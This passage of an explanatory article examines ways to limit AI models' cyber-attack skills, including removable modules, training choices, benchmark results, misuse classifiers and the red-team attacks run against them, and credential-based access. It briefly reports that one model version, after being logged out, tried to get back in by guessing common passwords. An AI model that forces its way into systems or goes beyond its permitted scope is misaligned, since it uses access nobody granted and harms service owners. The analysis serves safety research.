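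The improvement in resistance to relearning is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker always had half a million tokens while the models' own training text grew a hundredfold. The smallest model's attacker had over a fifth of the original text and recovered everything, whereas the largest model's attacker had about 1/500. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this trend is expected when the attacker's amount of data is fixed. A fairer test of scale would give the attacker more data as the model grows.

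Compute ratios also compare each model with an all-data model of the same size, and that baseline improves with size. Roland and colleagues note in a blog post that the bigger models were still better in absolute terms at what the method had removed. With its modules for the other three subjects off, the largest GRAM model predicted text in those subjects about as well as a five-billion-weight model trained on about 42 billion tokens of the full data. The smallest matched a tiny model trained on less than one billion tokens. A developer worried about attacks cares how capable the released model is, and a larger model can be more dangerous than a smaller one even if its compute ratio is lower.

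At five billion weights, GRAM's ratio for virology, the subject it kept, jumped to a surprising 1.51. The researchers trace this to how their program combined small batches of text into each update. For smaller models, it used a simple procedure that weakened the modules' learning, and the team compensated by showing the model more dual-use text. For the largest model, they switched to a procedure that kept each module's gradients separate, but they did not reduce the extra text. In one comparison at 200 million weights, the better procedure alone raised GRAM's ratio on the kept subject from 0.75 to 1.11. So results from the smaller models may understate how well GRAM serves vetted users, and a developer would have to get these training details right.

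### When half the labels are missing

The other argument for GRAM over LoRA concerns imperfectly labelled data. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million weights after hiding the labels on half of the data. The filtered and LoRA models treated unlabelled text as general data. In GRAM, the core and all four modules predicted the unlabelled text together and all learned from it. The team hoped that absorption would draw each subject into its own module. To get good results, they had to shrink each module to about an eighth of its usual relative size.

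| Method | General data | Subjects removed | Removed, after relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM's lead over filtering fell from 0.25 to 0.09 after relearning, so much of the knowledge GRAM seemed to have removed was easy to restore. Relearning did not improve the filtered model, which had already learned from half of the dual-use text during training.

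The researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half was representative of the unlabelled half. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It would catch a paper with "exploit" in the title but miss nearly every patch with a title like "Reject oversized images". The cyber module would then have few labelled examples that resemble the missed patches, so it might not absorb what the model learns from them. Roland and colleagues list this kind of labelling error among their subjects for future work. It seems the most important of those subjects for cyber, because the hardest material to label is also the closest to ordinary programming.

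### From predicting papers to attacking software

All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. That is usually a good guide to a model's general abilities, but it is a weaker guide here because the cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers that weren't specifically about carrying out attacks. To illustrate what the cyber module had learned, Roland and colleagues picked a sentence defining the success rate of attacks that make a machine-learning model misclassify its inputs. Without the module, the model was worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify". This is useful evidence that the module holds specialist vocabulary and ideas, but it is little evidence about whether the module helps the model exploit a memory error.

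The image program described earlier reserves too little memory for a very large picture. A GRAM model without its cyber module has still trained on all the ordinary code. If it is capable enough, it can learn from that code how 32-bit multiplication wraps round and what happens when a program writes past the end of a buffer. Without the module, it might lack the names of the relevant attack techniques and some of the ways round modern defences. A model trained on filtered data would lack the same knowledge, so GRAM's close match to filtering doesn't show how much cyber skill either model loses.

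A developer could route exploit code and detailed write-ups into the module rather than academic papers. This might work better, since techniques for getting round defences appear less often in ordinary text than general discussion of security does. It might also work worse, because exploit code looks much more like normal code than Lisp does.

The models were also too basic to test on real attacks. None had gone through reinforcement learning or instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation. In a coding model, it could easily weaken it, because reinforcement learning on debugging tasks would update the core. If those tasks taught skills that also help with exploitation, deleting the cyber module afterwards would not remove them. The developer could try routing at that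 stage too, as Ward and colleagues did for cheating, but would need labels for which attempts involved cyber skill.

The practical test that unlearning needs, with real software flaws and ordinary debugging tasks, would also suit GRAM. Testers would run it with the cyber module on, with the module off, and again after relearning. But the model would first have to be able to exploit some real flaws, and a model with five billion weights is probably too small for that.

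A LessWrong reader of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether a strong enough model could re-derive what the developer removed. A reply argued that the same question applies to filtering and that both methods would still be worth using.

### Two related methods

DEMix, the older method that gives each kind of data its own neurons, makes all its modules the same size and has no shared core MLP. A module for a small subject therefore has to learn grammar and common vocabulary from very little text. In the story experiment, DEMix had a compute ratio of 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep. GRAM avoids this problem with a large core that is always on, but ordinary programming skill also accumulates in that core.

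A method called NULLs, developed at about the same time as GRAM, divides knowledge much more finely. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly six million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always on, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. Each article's title determined which 100 sinks were on for it. To unlearn an article, the developer stops using its set of sinks.

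NULLs lets all gradients reach the shared neurons. Those neurons train on every article, so updates from millions of other articles tend to overwrite a fact that appears in only one. Other articles interfere far less with the article's own sinks, because few of them use those sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, after which training does little to store it in the shared neurons. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons and persist.

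Ghosal and colleagues found that switching off an article's sinks had about the same effect on its facts as retraining the model without the article. In another test, they removed the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned the model on part of the text. The model relearned at about the same rate as one that had never seen the books, whereas fine-tuning reversed unlearning with NPO within ten steps. NULLs scored about the same as a standard model on four general benchmarks.

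NULLs suits a publisher who wants one book removed from a model. Its main strength is a drawback for cyber because a common exploitation technique appears in many write-ups and would tend to end up in the shared neurons. A developer could treat all the write-ups as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the seven Harry Potter books, but would have to choose that grouping before training. Anything the model could learn from ordinary code would still be in the shared neurons. The tests measured facts and book text, so they give no direct evidence about skills.

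### Use in commercial models

When Anthropic announced the research, it said it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and wasn't sure it ever would. That statement was still on its page in early October 2026. Roland and colleagues expect that adding GRAM to a commercial training system would take significant effort and bring complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. A developer would also have to choose the sensitive subjects and label the data before an expensive pretraining run, then keep the modules separate through every later stage of training.

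## Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5: commercial models held back on cyber

Anthropic has tried a simpler approach than a removable module for its commercial models. It left cyber practice tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 but went ahead with the rest. The results are probably the best public evidence of how much cyber skill a strong general model picks up anyway.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview got its skills

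The policy followed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general release in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. He called the model "extremely autonomous" and said its sophisticated reasoning gave it the skills of an advanced security researcher. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks.

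Mythos Preview's other scores fit this account. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that it scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the score rose from 42.3% to 97.6%. Anthropic also combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index of general capability, and found that the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had earlier, depending on where the company split the timeline. The company credits the gains it could identify to human research but keeps the details private, so outsiders can't check whether any of that research concerned security.

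Exploitation improved far more than coding did. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws, a model receives the vulnerable software and an input that triggers the flaw, and must write an attack that runs unauthorised code. Cheng and colleagues report that, with two hours per task and the usual defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. If general gains caused this, a 13-point rise on a coding test can come with a tenfold rise in working exploits, and developers would find it harder to hold cyber skill steady while coding improves.

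One exploit also suggests that Mythos Preview did more than recall what it had read. Seunghyun Lee, one of the researchers behind ExploitBench, had once discussed a plan for attacking one of its 41 V8 flaws with the person who wrote an existing exploit. They had dismissed the plan as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, although Lee knew of no public information about the technique. Its exploit worked almost every time, while the public ones had been unreliable.

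### Opus 4.7 and an unexplained reduction

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview and that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Differentially reducing a capability means lowering it relative to the model's other capabilities.

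Anthropic's announcement doesn't include an explanation of how the company tried to limit Opus 4.7's cyber skills. It could have dropped cyber tasks from reinforcement learning, filtered the training data or edited the finished weights, and each would produce a different kind of model. Anthropic also didn't publish scores for a version of Opus 4.7 made without those limits, which would show how much effect they had.

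Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on the SWE-bench coding test, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7*, leaving about a third fewer problems unsolved than Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that the score on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. But Opus 4.7 did not improve on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability in real software from a general description. It scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%, a difference of about ten of the 1,507 tasks, which could easily be chance.

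Better coding with no change on a cyber test is roughly what a differential reduction should produce. The evidence is thin, though, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the CyberGym score would have risen without the experiment. Opus 4.7 also kept some attack skill. Cheng and colleagues tested whether models could steal funds from simulated smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview managed to exploit a contract called truebit.

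### Opus 4.8 and the decision to leave out practice

Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Two months later, Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided training" Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. It has not said whether this was also the method it tried on Opus 4.7.

The table compares the spring models with their safeguards off, using figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (2026). ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for the stages between triggering a flaw and running code of the attacker's choice. The Firefox test gives each model crashes that Opus 4.6 found in an old version of the browser, and 250 attempts to turn them into working exploits. The test runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox. OSS-Fuzz, an internal test named after a Google project, gives the model about 830 starting points in open-source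 software but no hints about where the flaws are.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench, average flags | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Opus 4.8 had no deliberate cyber training, but it beat Opus 4.7 on the first four measures. The number of Firefox exploits rose from 3 to 22. OSS-Fuzz was the only test on which Opus 4.8 did not improve, and Anthropic considers the two models roughly equal there. Opus 4.7 did slightly better in the upper grades, reaching the second-highest grade on three targets, while Opus 4.8 did not reach that grade on any.

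Whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7 may have held cyber skill down more firmly than leaving out practice on cyber tasks did for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was also a better coding model, which alone could explain the rise in cyber skill. Either way, avoiding cyber tasks didn't stop that rise.

### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Opus 5 came out on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model uses slightly weaker wording than the announcement. In it, Anthropic says it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. This wording doesn't rule out accidental practice, since Anthropic doesn't define a cyber task and ordinary exercises in fixing memory errors would rehearse some of the same work.

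The choice also concerns tasks rather than pretraining text. The card mentions data cleaning and filtering in general terms, but Anthropic does not claim to have removed writing about attacks from the pretraining data, and Opus 5 was presumably trained on a great deal of it.

Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the Mythos line, is the natural comparison. The next table gives the results with safeguards off. The fifth column divides Opus 5's score by Mythos 5's. The last shows how far Opus 5 moved from the score of Opus 4.8 towards that of Mythos 5:

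gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Ratio | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 0.99 | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 | 31% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 0.97 | 87% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 0.59 | 55% |
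| ExploitBench, average flags | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 0.94 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.72 | 41% |

On all three tests that record both early and complete success, Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 on early success but falls behind on complete success. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind at exploiting them.

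Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 matters at least as much as its gap to Mythos 5. Full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99, in what works out to 410 attempts per model. Opus 5 also matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April, on some measures. It averaged 10.14 flags on ExploitBench, against 9.90 for Mythos Preview, and caused a crash on 79.4% of OSS-Fuzz targets, against 76.7%. (Anthropic allowed more time and more trials on ExploitBench in July, but Opus 4.8's score barely changed, so this probably made little difference.) Mythos Preview remained ahead on full exploits, by 12 to 4 on OSS-Fuzz and 70.8% to 52.4% on Firefox. So in about three and a half months, a general model with no deliberate cyber training had caught up with Mythos Preview on the earlier stages of developing an exploit, and on part of the later ones.

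Results on ExploitGym are similar. Anthropic used a version with 869 flaws and set time limits of two and six hours. It describes Opus 5 as a substantial improvement on Opus 4.8 that approaches Mythos 5 under the two-hour limit. These scores call for caution because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. A program checks separately that the attack worked, so a model can't invent a success, but a lenient judge could accept attacks that took an easier route. In the earlier results that Cheng and colleagues reported for Mythos Preview, 69 of its 226 successful attacks didn't count because they had used some other flaw.

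### Why the early stages carry over better

The obvious explanation is that, as with the image program, finding flaws is mostly ordinary programming, which Opus 5 got better at. In one example from the announcement, it found the root cause of a real bug in a package manager and fixed an edge case that the community's patch had missed.

The OSS-Fuzz grades also make finding bugs look easier than it is. Any memory-safety crash scores 0.2, while full marks require the model to take control of what the program does next. The three strongest models each crashed 76% to 80% of targets, which may mean that only very difficult targets are left. If so, the ratio of 0.99 understates the difference in skill between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

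The Firefox test supplies the crashes, so it leaves the model little to find, though Anthropic also reads the results as evidence about finding vulnerabilities. A model earns partial credit for register control, an early stage of exploitation in which it controls values in the processor's small storage slots. Opus 5 got that far in 218 of 250 attempts, compared with 225 for Mythos 5, so it had clearly learned some exploitation as well as some finding.

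The models differed in how often they finished the exploit after gaining at least partial control. Mythos 5 did so in 98% of those attempts, Mythos Preview in 82%, Opus 5 in 60%, Opus 4.8 in 13% and Opus 4.7 in 3%.

Two reasons could explain why Opus 5 finishes less often. The first is that it lacks specialist techniques, such as ways to turn a small memory error into full control, because it never practiced them in training. If so, leaving out cyber tasks has withheld a particular part of the skill.

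The second is that exploits have many steps, and a slightly less reliable model is more likely to fail at one of them. If an exploit takes ten steps and all must work, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 82% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 93% of the time finishes about 48%, even though neither model lacks any particular technique. The same would happen in any long task, and the remedy would be a better general model.

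If Opus 5 lacks techniques, its successors could keep improving at programming without catching up on exploits. If it is only less reliable, the gap should close as general models improve, even without cyber training. The ExploitBench flags record how far each attempt got, so they could help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic publishes only the averages. Failures clustered at one stage would point to a missing technique, while failures spread along the whole chain would point to unreliability.

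The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 supports the second explanation, at least in part. Neither model had cyber practice, yet the share of promising Firefox attempts that ended in a full exploit rose from 13% to 60%. General improvement must account for most of that increase, unless some of Opus 5's other training happened to include the relevant techniques.

Finding an unplanned way round an obstacle is a general skill that is valuable in engineering, and it is also roughly what an exploit developer does. On one task, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a drawing of a machine part but deliberately gave it no means of viewing the drawing. The model wrote its own program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels, then rebuilt the part. The two uses sometimes overlap. During internal use, an intermediate version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing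 common passwords.

### Why the gap depends on the test

Opus 5 produced 31% as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox and 75% as many on ExploitBench. The share rises roughly with how much help each test gives the model. On OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in fully patched software and then decide whether it is worth pursuing. The Firefox test supplies crashes, but the model still has to work out which are useful. ExploitBench supplies both a flaw and the patch that fixes it, which shows where the mistake was.

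ExploitBench leaves more defences on than the Firefox test, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the order. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of its Firefox attempts but only 32% of its ExploitBench attempts.

Published material may be part of the reason. The ExploitBench flaws come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, and exploits for at least some of them were already public. A model that had read about them in pretraining would have a head start. A flaw that a model has just discovered on OSS-Fuzz has no published exploit. This explanation would fit a model that has read about attacks but never practised them, but it is a guess that Anthropic hasn't tested.

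The OSS-Fuzz figure is also based on only 17 exploits, split 13 to 4. If the two models were equally good and their results independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty. Given the other tests, the gap is probably real, but the figure of 31% is much less certain than it looks. The Firefox result, with 131 exploits against 221, is far more reliable.

Telling a model to keep trying has a smaller effect. In one version of ExploitBench, the testing program does this whenever a model stops early, which raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 flags to 10.14. An attacker can write such a prompt in a few seconds, so the higher figure is more relevant.

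The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench to test whether a model can run a whole attack, which requires ordering the stages, choosing between branches, respecting constraints and recovering from its own errors. The networks include simulated employees, some more careful than others, and defensive monitoring that responds. Opus 5 closed 41% of the gap on this test, the lowest figure in the table apart from full exploits on OSS-Fuzz. But Anthropic ran only nine of the challenges, so one unusual challenge could move the average by several points.

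### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested whole attacks and found no such gap. It had called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models and said cyber performance was already improving rapidly. Two years before that, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Anthropic gave the institute an early version of Opus 5, and the institute tested it on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic reprints the findings in the system card.

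| Range | Opus 5 | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, a company network | Solved in 8 of 10 attempts | Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview did about as well |
| Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences | Reached step 22 of 23 at best | Both Mythos models reached step 21 at best but completed more steps on average |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Captured 3 of 5 flags at best | Only Mythos Preview solved it, in 3 of 10 attempts |

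In an earlier test in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). On Cooling Tower, Opus 5 got further on average than Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 is clearly better at writing exploits.

The institute judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it has gained access, and about as capable of this as the two Mythos models. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5's cyber capabilities are weaker than Mythos 5's. Both can be right because the tests measure different skills. The institute's ranges contain weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. Moving through such a network takes patience, planning and knowledge of ordinary system administration, and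 much less of the low-level memory work that Opus 5 has difficulty with.

An attacker who has already got into a badly maintained network may not need to invent an exploit for a modern browser, though that is the more impressive skill. Judging by these ranges, leaving out cyber practice did little to limit attacks from inside such networks.

The ranges are easier than real networks in some respects. They are small, nobody defends them, and the software records suspicious activity without acting on it. The model also starts with a foothold and a stated goal. CyScenarioBench's additions include responsive monitoring, which might explain why Opus 5 did worse there. However, the institute expects a larger token budget would improve performance.

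### Why this is not a controlled experiment

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 can't isolate how much Anthropic's decision to leave cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training contributed to the gap in exploitation. They are different models, and Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, their training data or how much computing power went into them. Anthropic also doesn't say in the announcement whether Mythos 5 had cyber training.

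The best argument that the choice did matter is that Opus 5 performs well on programming tasks outside cyber, which would be surprising if it were simply a less capable programmer. On Frontier-Bench, a set of software engineering tasks, it scored higher than every other model in Anthropic's comparison at the time. On CursorBench, a programming benchmark, it came within 0.5% of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable general-access model. It also beat Mythos 5 on some of Anthropic's own research tasks. In the harder version of one, where the model has to speed up code for training a language model, Opus 5 achieved an average speedup of 14.2 times, compared with 8.4 for Mythos 5.

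Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 on some other evaluations. In a task that involves writing a new compiler, Mythos 5 passed 85.3% of the complex tests and Opus 5 passed 80.9%. Writing a compiler takes long chains of precise low-level work, so this task may be a better guide to exploit development than most coding benchmarks. Mythos 5 was also better at forecasting time series. Anthropic doesn't consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5.

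Mythos Preview fits the argument least well. It completed 70.8% of its Firefox attempts, more than Opus 5 did three months later. If reports are right that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, then a model can become very good at exploitation without such training, and Opus 5 is behind for some other reason, perhaps because it is smaller. The same reason could account for some or all of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

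A proper test would take two copies of a partly trained model and give them the same amount of further training, one on cyber tasks and the other on ordinary programming. The difference between their scores would show what cyber practice adds. Anthropic could run this experiment, at considerable cost, but has published nothing like it.

Without that comparison, leaving out practice could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the gap. Even on the most favourable reading, Opus 5 produces more than half as many Firefox exploits as Mythos 5.

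A relearning test would also help by showing how quickly Opus 5 could catch up after a small amount of cyber practice. There is reason to expect it to learn quickly, because it already gains partial control in 87% of its Firefox attempts.

In addition to the training choice, Anthropic released Opus 5 with classifiers that block requests to generate exploits, but it allows every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

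## Restricting who may use the cyber skills of a shared model

Classifiers like those on Opus 5 matter even more for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, but only vetted customers can use Mythos 5. Anthropic avoided giving Opus 5 practice at attacks, but it left the skill in Fable 5 and restricted who could use it.

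Anthropic's test results are consistent with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sharing a single underlying model. Anthropic tested both on harmful requests in seven languages, without the filters it adds in production. Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic describes the process for Opus 5, which uses Fable 5's cyber classifier with one exception. A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The probe takes little extra compute because the model calculates those activations anyway, so it can screen all traffic and leave only a fraction for the slower classifier.

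Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful cyber exchanges and then added attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these can enable large-scale misuse.

Users usually still get an answer when a request is blocked. Anthropic's own apps send requests flagged on Opus 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 by default, and developers using the API can turn this on. In Anthropic's runs of the Frontier-Bench coding test, Opus 4.8 also answered whenever the classifiers blocked a request to Opus 5 or Fable 5.

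The fallback protects against misuse mainly because Opus 4.8 is much worse at writing exploits. But Opus 4.8 is also worse at programming, and it handles the whole request. An engineer whose debugging question triggers the classifier loses the stronger model's reasoning along with its cyber skills, even if the question only needed the reasoning.

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts blocks on work such as bug bounty hunting (finding flaws for a reward) and vulnerability research. Companies can also apply to have restrictions lifted for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

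### Where Opus 5's classifiers draw the line

Fable 5's classifiers block vulnerability finding for ordinary users, while Opus 5's make an exception if the user has the source code.

| Request to Opus 5 | Ordinary users |
| --- | --- |
| Writing secure code, patching known flaws, responding to an incident | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in source code | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in compiled binaries | Blocked |
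| Penetration testing | Blocked |
| Generating exploits | Blocked |

A compiled binary is a program in the form a processor runs, without the source code its programmers wrote. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code usually maintain the software, while attackers more often have only the binary, though it accepts that some people examine binaries for innocent reasons.

This is a sensible guess about who is asking, but it works poorly for open-source software. Anyone can download the source code of Firefox or the Linux kernel, so an attacker can ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in them just as a maintainer can. Some defenders also have to work with binaries because they are checking a product whose maker keeps the source code private. Binary analysis was one of the main features of GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI released to vetted defenders in April 2026, according to The Next Web's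 *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

Anthropic also found that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but falls further behind at exploiting them. The restrictions draw roughly the same line, so they protect most against exploitation, where the model was already weaker.

### The cost of false flags

Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. This figure is relative, so users can't tell from it how often either model's classifiers will interrupt their work.

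Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier can mostly interrupt innocent people. Take an example with invented numbers, in which 100 of 100,000 security-related requests come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Cutting the false flags by 85% leaves about 300, or about three for every malicious request flagged.

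Some of the improvement in Opus 5 comes from a change of policy rather than better detection. The policy used to block requests to find flaws in source code, and now it allows them. Anthropic also tested the classifiers on security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, using another language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did and caught nearly as many harmful requests.

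The figures for vulnerability finding probably underrepresent the kinds of requests that Anthropic's monitoring probes miss, because Anthropic drew its sample from traffic that the probes had flagged.

### Attempts to get past the classifiers

Anthropic tests its classifiers with an automated attacker, a language model without safeguards that tries to get the protected model to help with a cyberattack. The attacker can make 400 calls, learns when it has been blocked, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files in a test environment. The attacker rarely succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.

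Outside testers had similar results. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours without completing any. An automated attack by Gray Swan also failed after 150 attempts at each task.

These tests are short compared with the time determined attackers have after a release. People have reported bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in July that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for either model. It defines a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find and use, works for many kinds of attack and gives the attacker a lot of extra capability. A jailbreak that works for only one task wouldn't meet that definition but could still do damage.

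### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI also restricts access by type of customer, but its most permissive product appears to have different weights from its general one. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a cybersecurity model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI released in September. That would fit OpenAI's earlier practice, since GPT-5.6 Cyber was a more permissive version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

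Vetted customers get access through a program called Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for offensive testing.

| Customer | Access |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT subscribers and API developers | Astra for defensive work such as secure code review, with exploit creation blocked |
| Approved Daybreak customers at Astra's launch | Astra for common defensive tasks, but not for developing exploits |
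| A small group of partners | Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities |
| Selected Daybreak Red customers, from November | GPT-6 Cyber |

The first row comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* and the next two from Fortune (2026). OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without step-by-step direction, if it has suitable tools and access. OpenAI released Astra to the public and relies on safeguards to keep most users from using these skills.

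### How much specialist training adds

On ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. Android Central reports that Astra, the general model, scored 42.4%, about ten points above the previous specialist and about six below the new one.

If GPT-6 Cyber is Astra with further training, Astra already had most of the skill that ExploitGym measures. Keeping GPT-6 Cyber from the public would then hold back relatively little skill, so public safety would depend much more on the controls on Astra.

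But the small gap doesn't show that Astra's skill came from general reasoning, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on plenty of cyber tasks before making the specialist version. If so, the six points would show the effect of extra cyber training, not the effect of cyber training on a model that has had none. Opus 5 is better evidence of whether cyber skill comes from general reasoning, since Anthropic says that it avoided training the model on cyber tasks.

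The scores may also not be strictly comparable, because they come from launches two months apart and a longer time limit could raise either one. If any of the failures behind Astra's 42.4% were refusals, the difference in skill is smaller than six points. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, quotes OpenAI's claim that the specialist does better on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request."

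Results from the previous generation also suggest that specialist training adds little to a model's skill at some kinds of exploitation. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access on ExploitBench. This benchmark leaves more defences switched on than OpenAI's version of ExploitGym and gives the model less information about the flaw. With the standard limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, did better and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed when both models had 600 turns.

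A new generation of general model made a much bigger difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that benchmark is no longer useful for such comparisons.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets, which matters when a customer has permission to attack one system but not a neighboring one. In a version of ExploitGym with a tempting service outside the permitted scope, the model left that service alone in 99.93% of tests, and in all of them when it had extra safety instructions. The failure rate without those instructions, about seven in 10,000, is low but could still cause trouble for a service that runs a very large number of tasks.

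### The case for checking credentials

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, explains that a developer might check who is asking because the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A filter that judges only the content of a request will therefore refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers, wherever the developer draws the line. Current systems try to infer the user's purpose from the request, but an attacker can write anything in it.

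Wybitul proposes sorting the model's outputs into risk categories and requiring a credential for the risky ones. The rule can be written as:

allow the answer if required credentials(category of the answer) ⊆ credentials(user)

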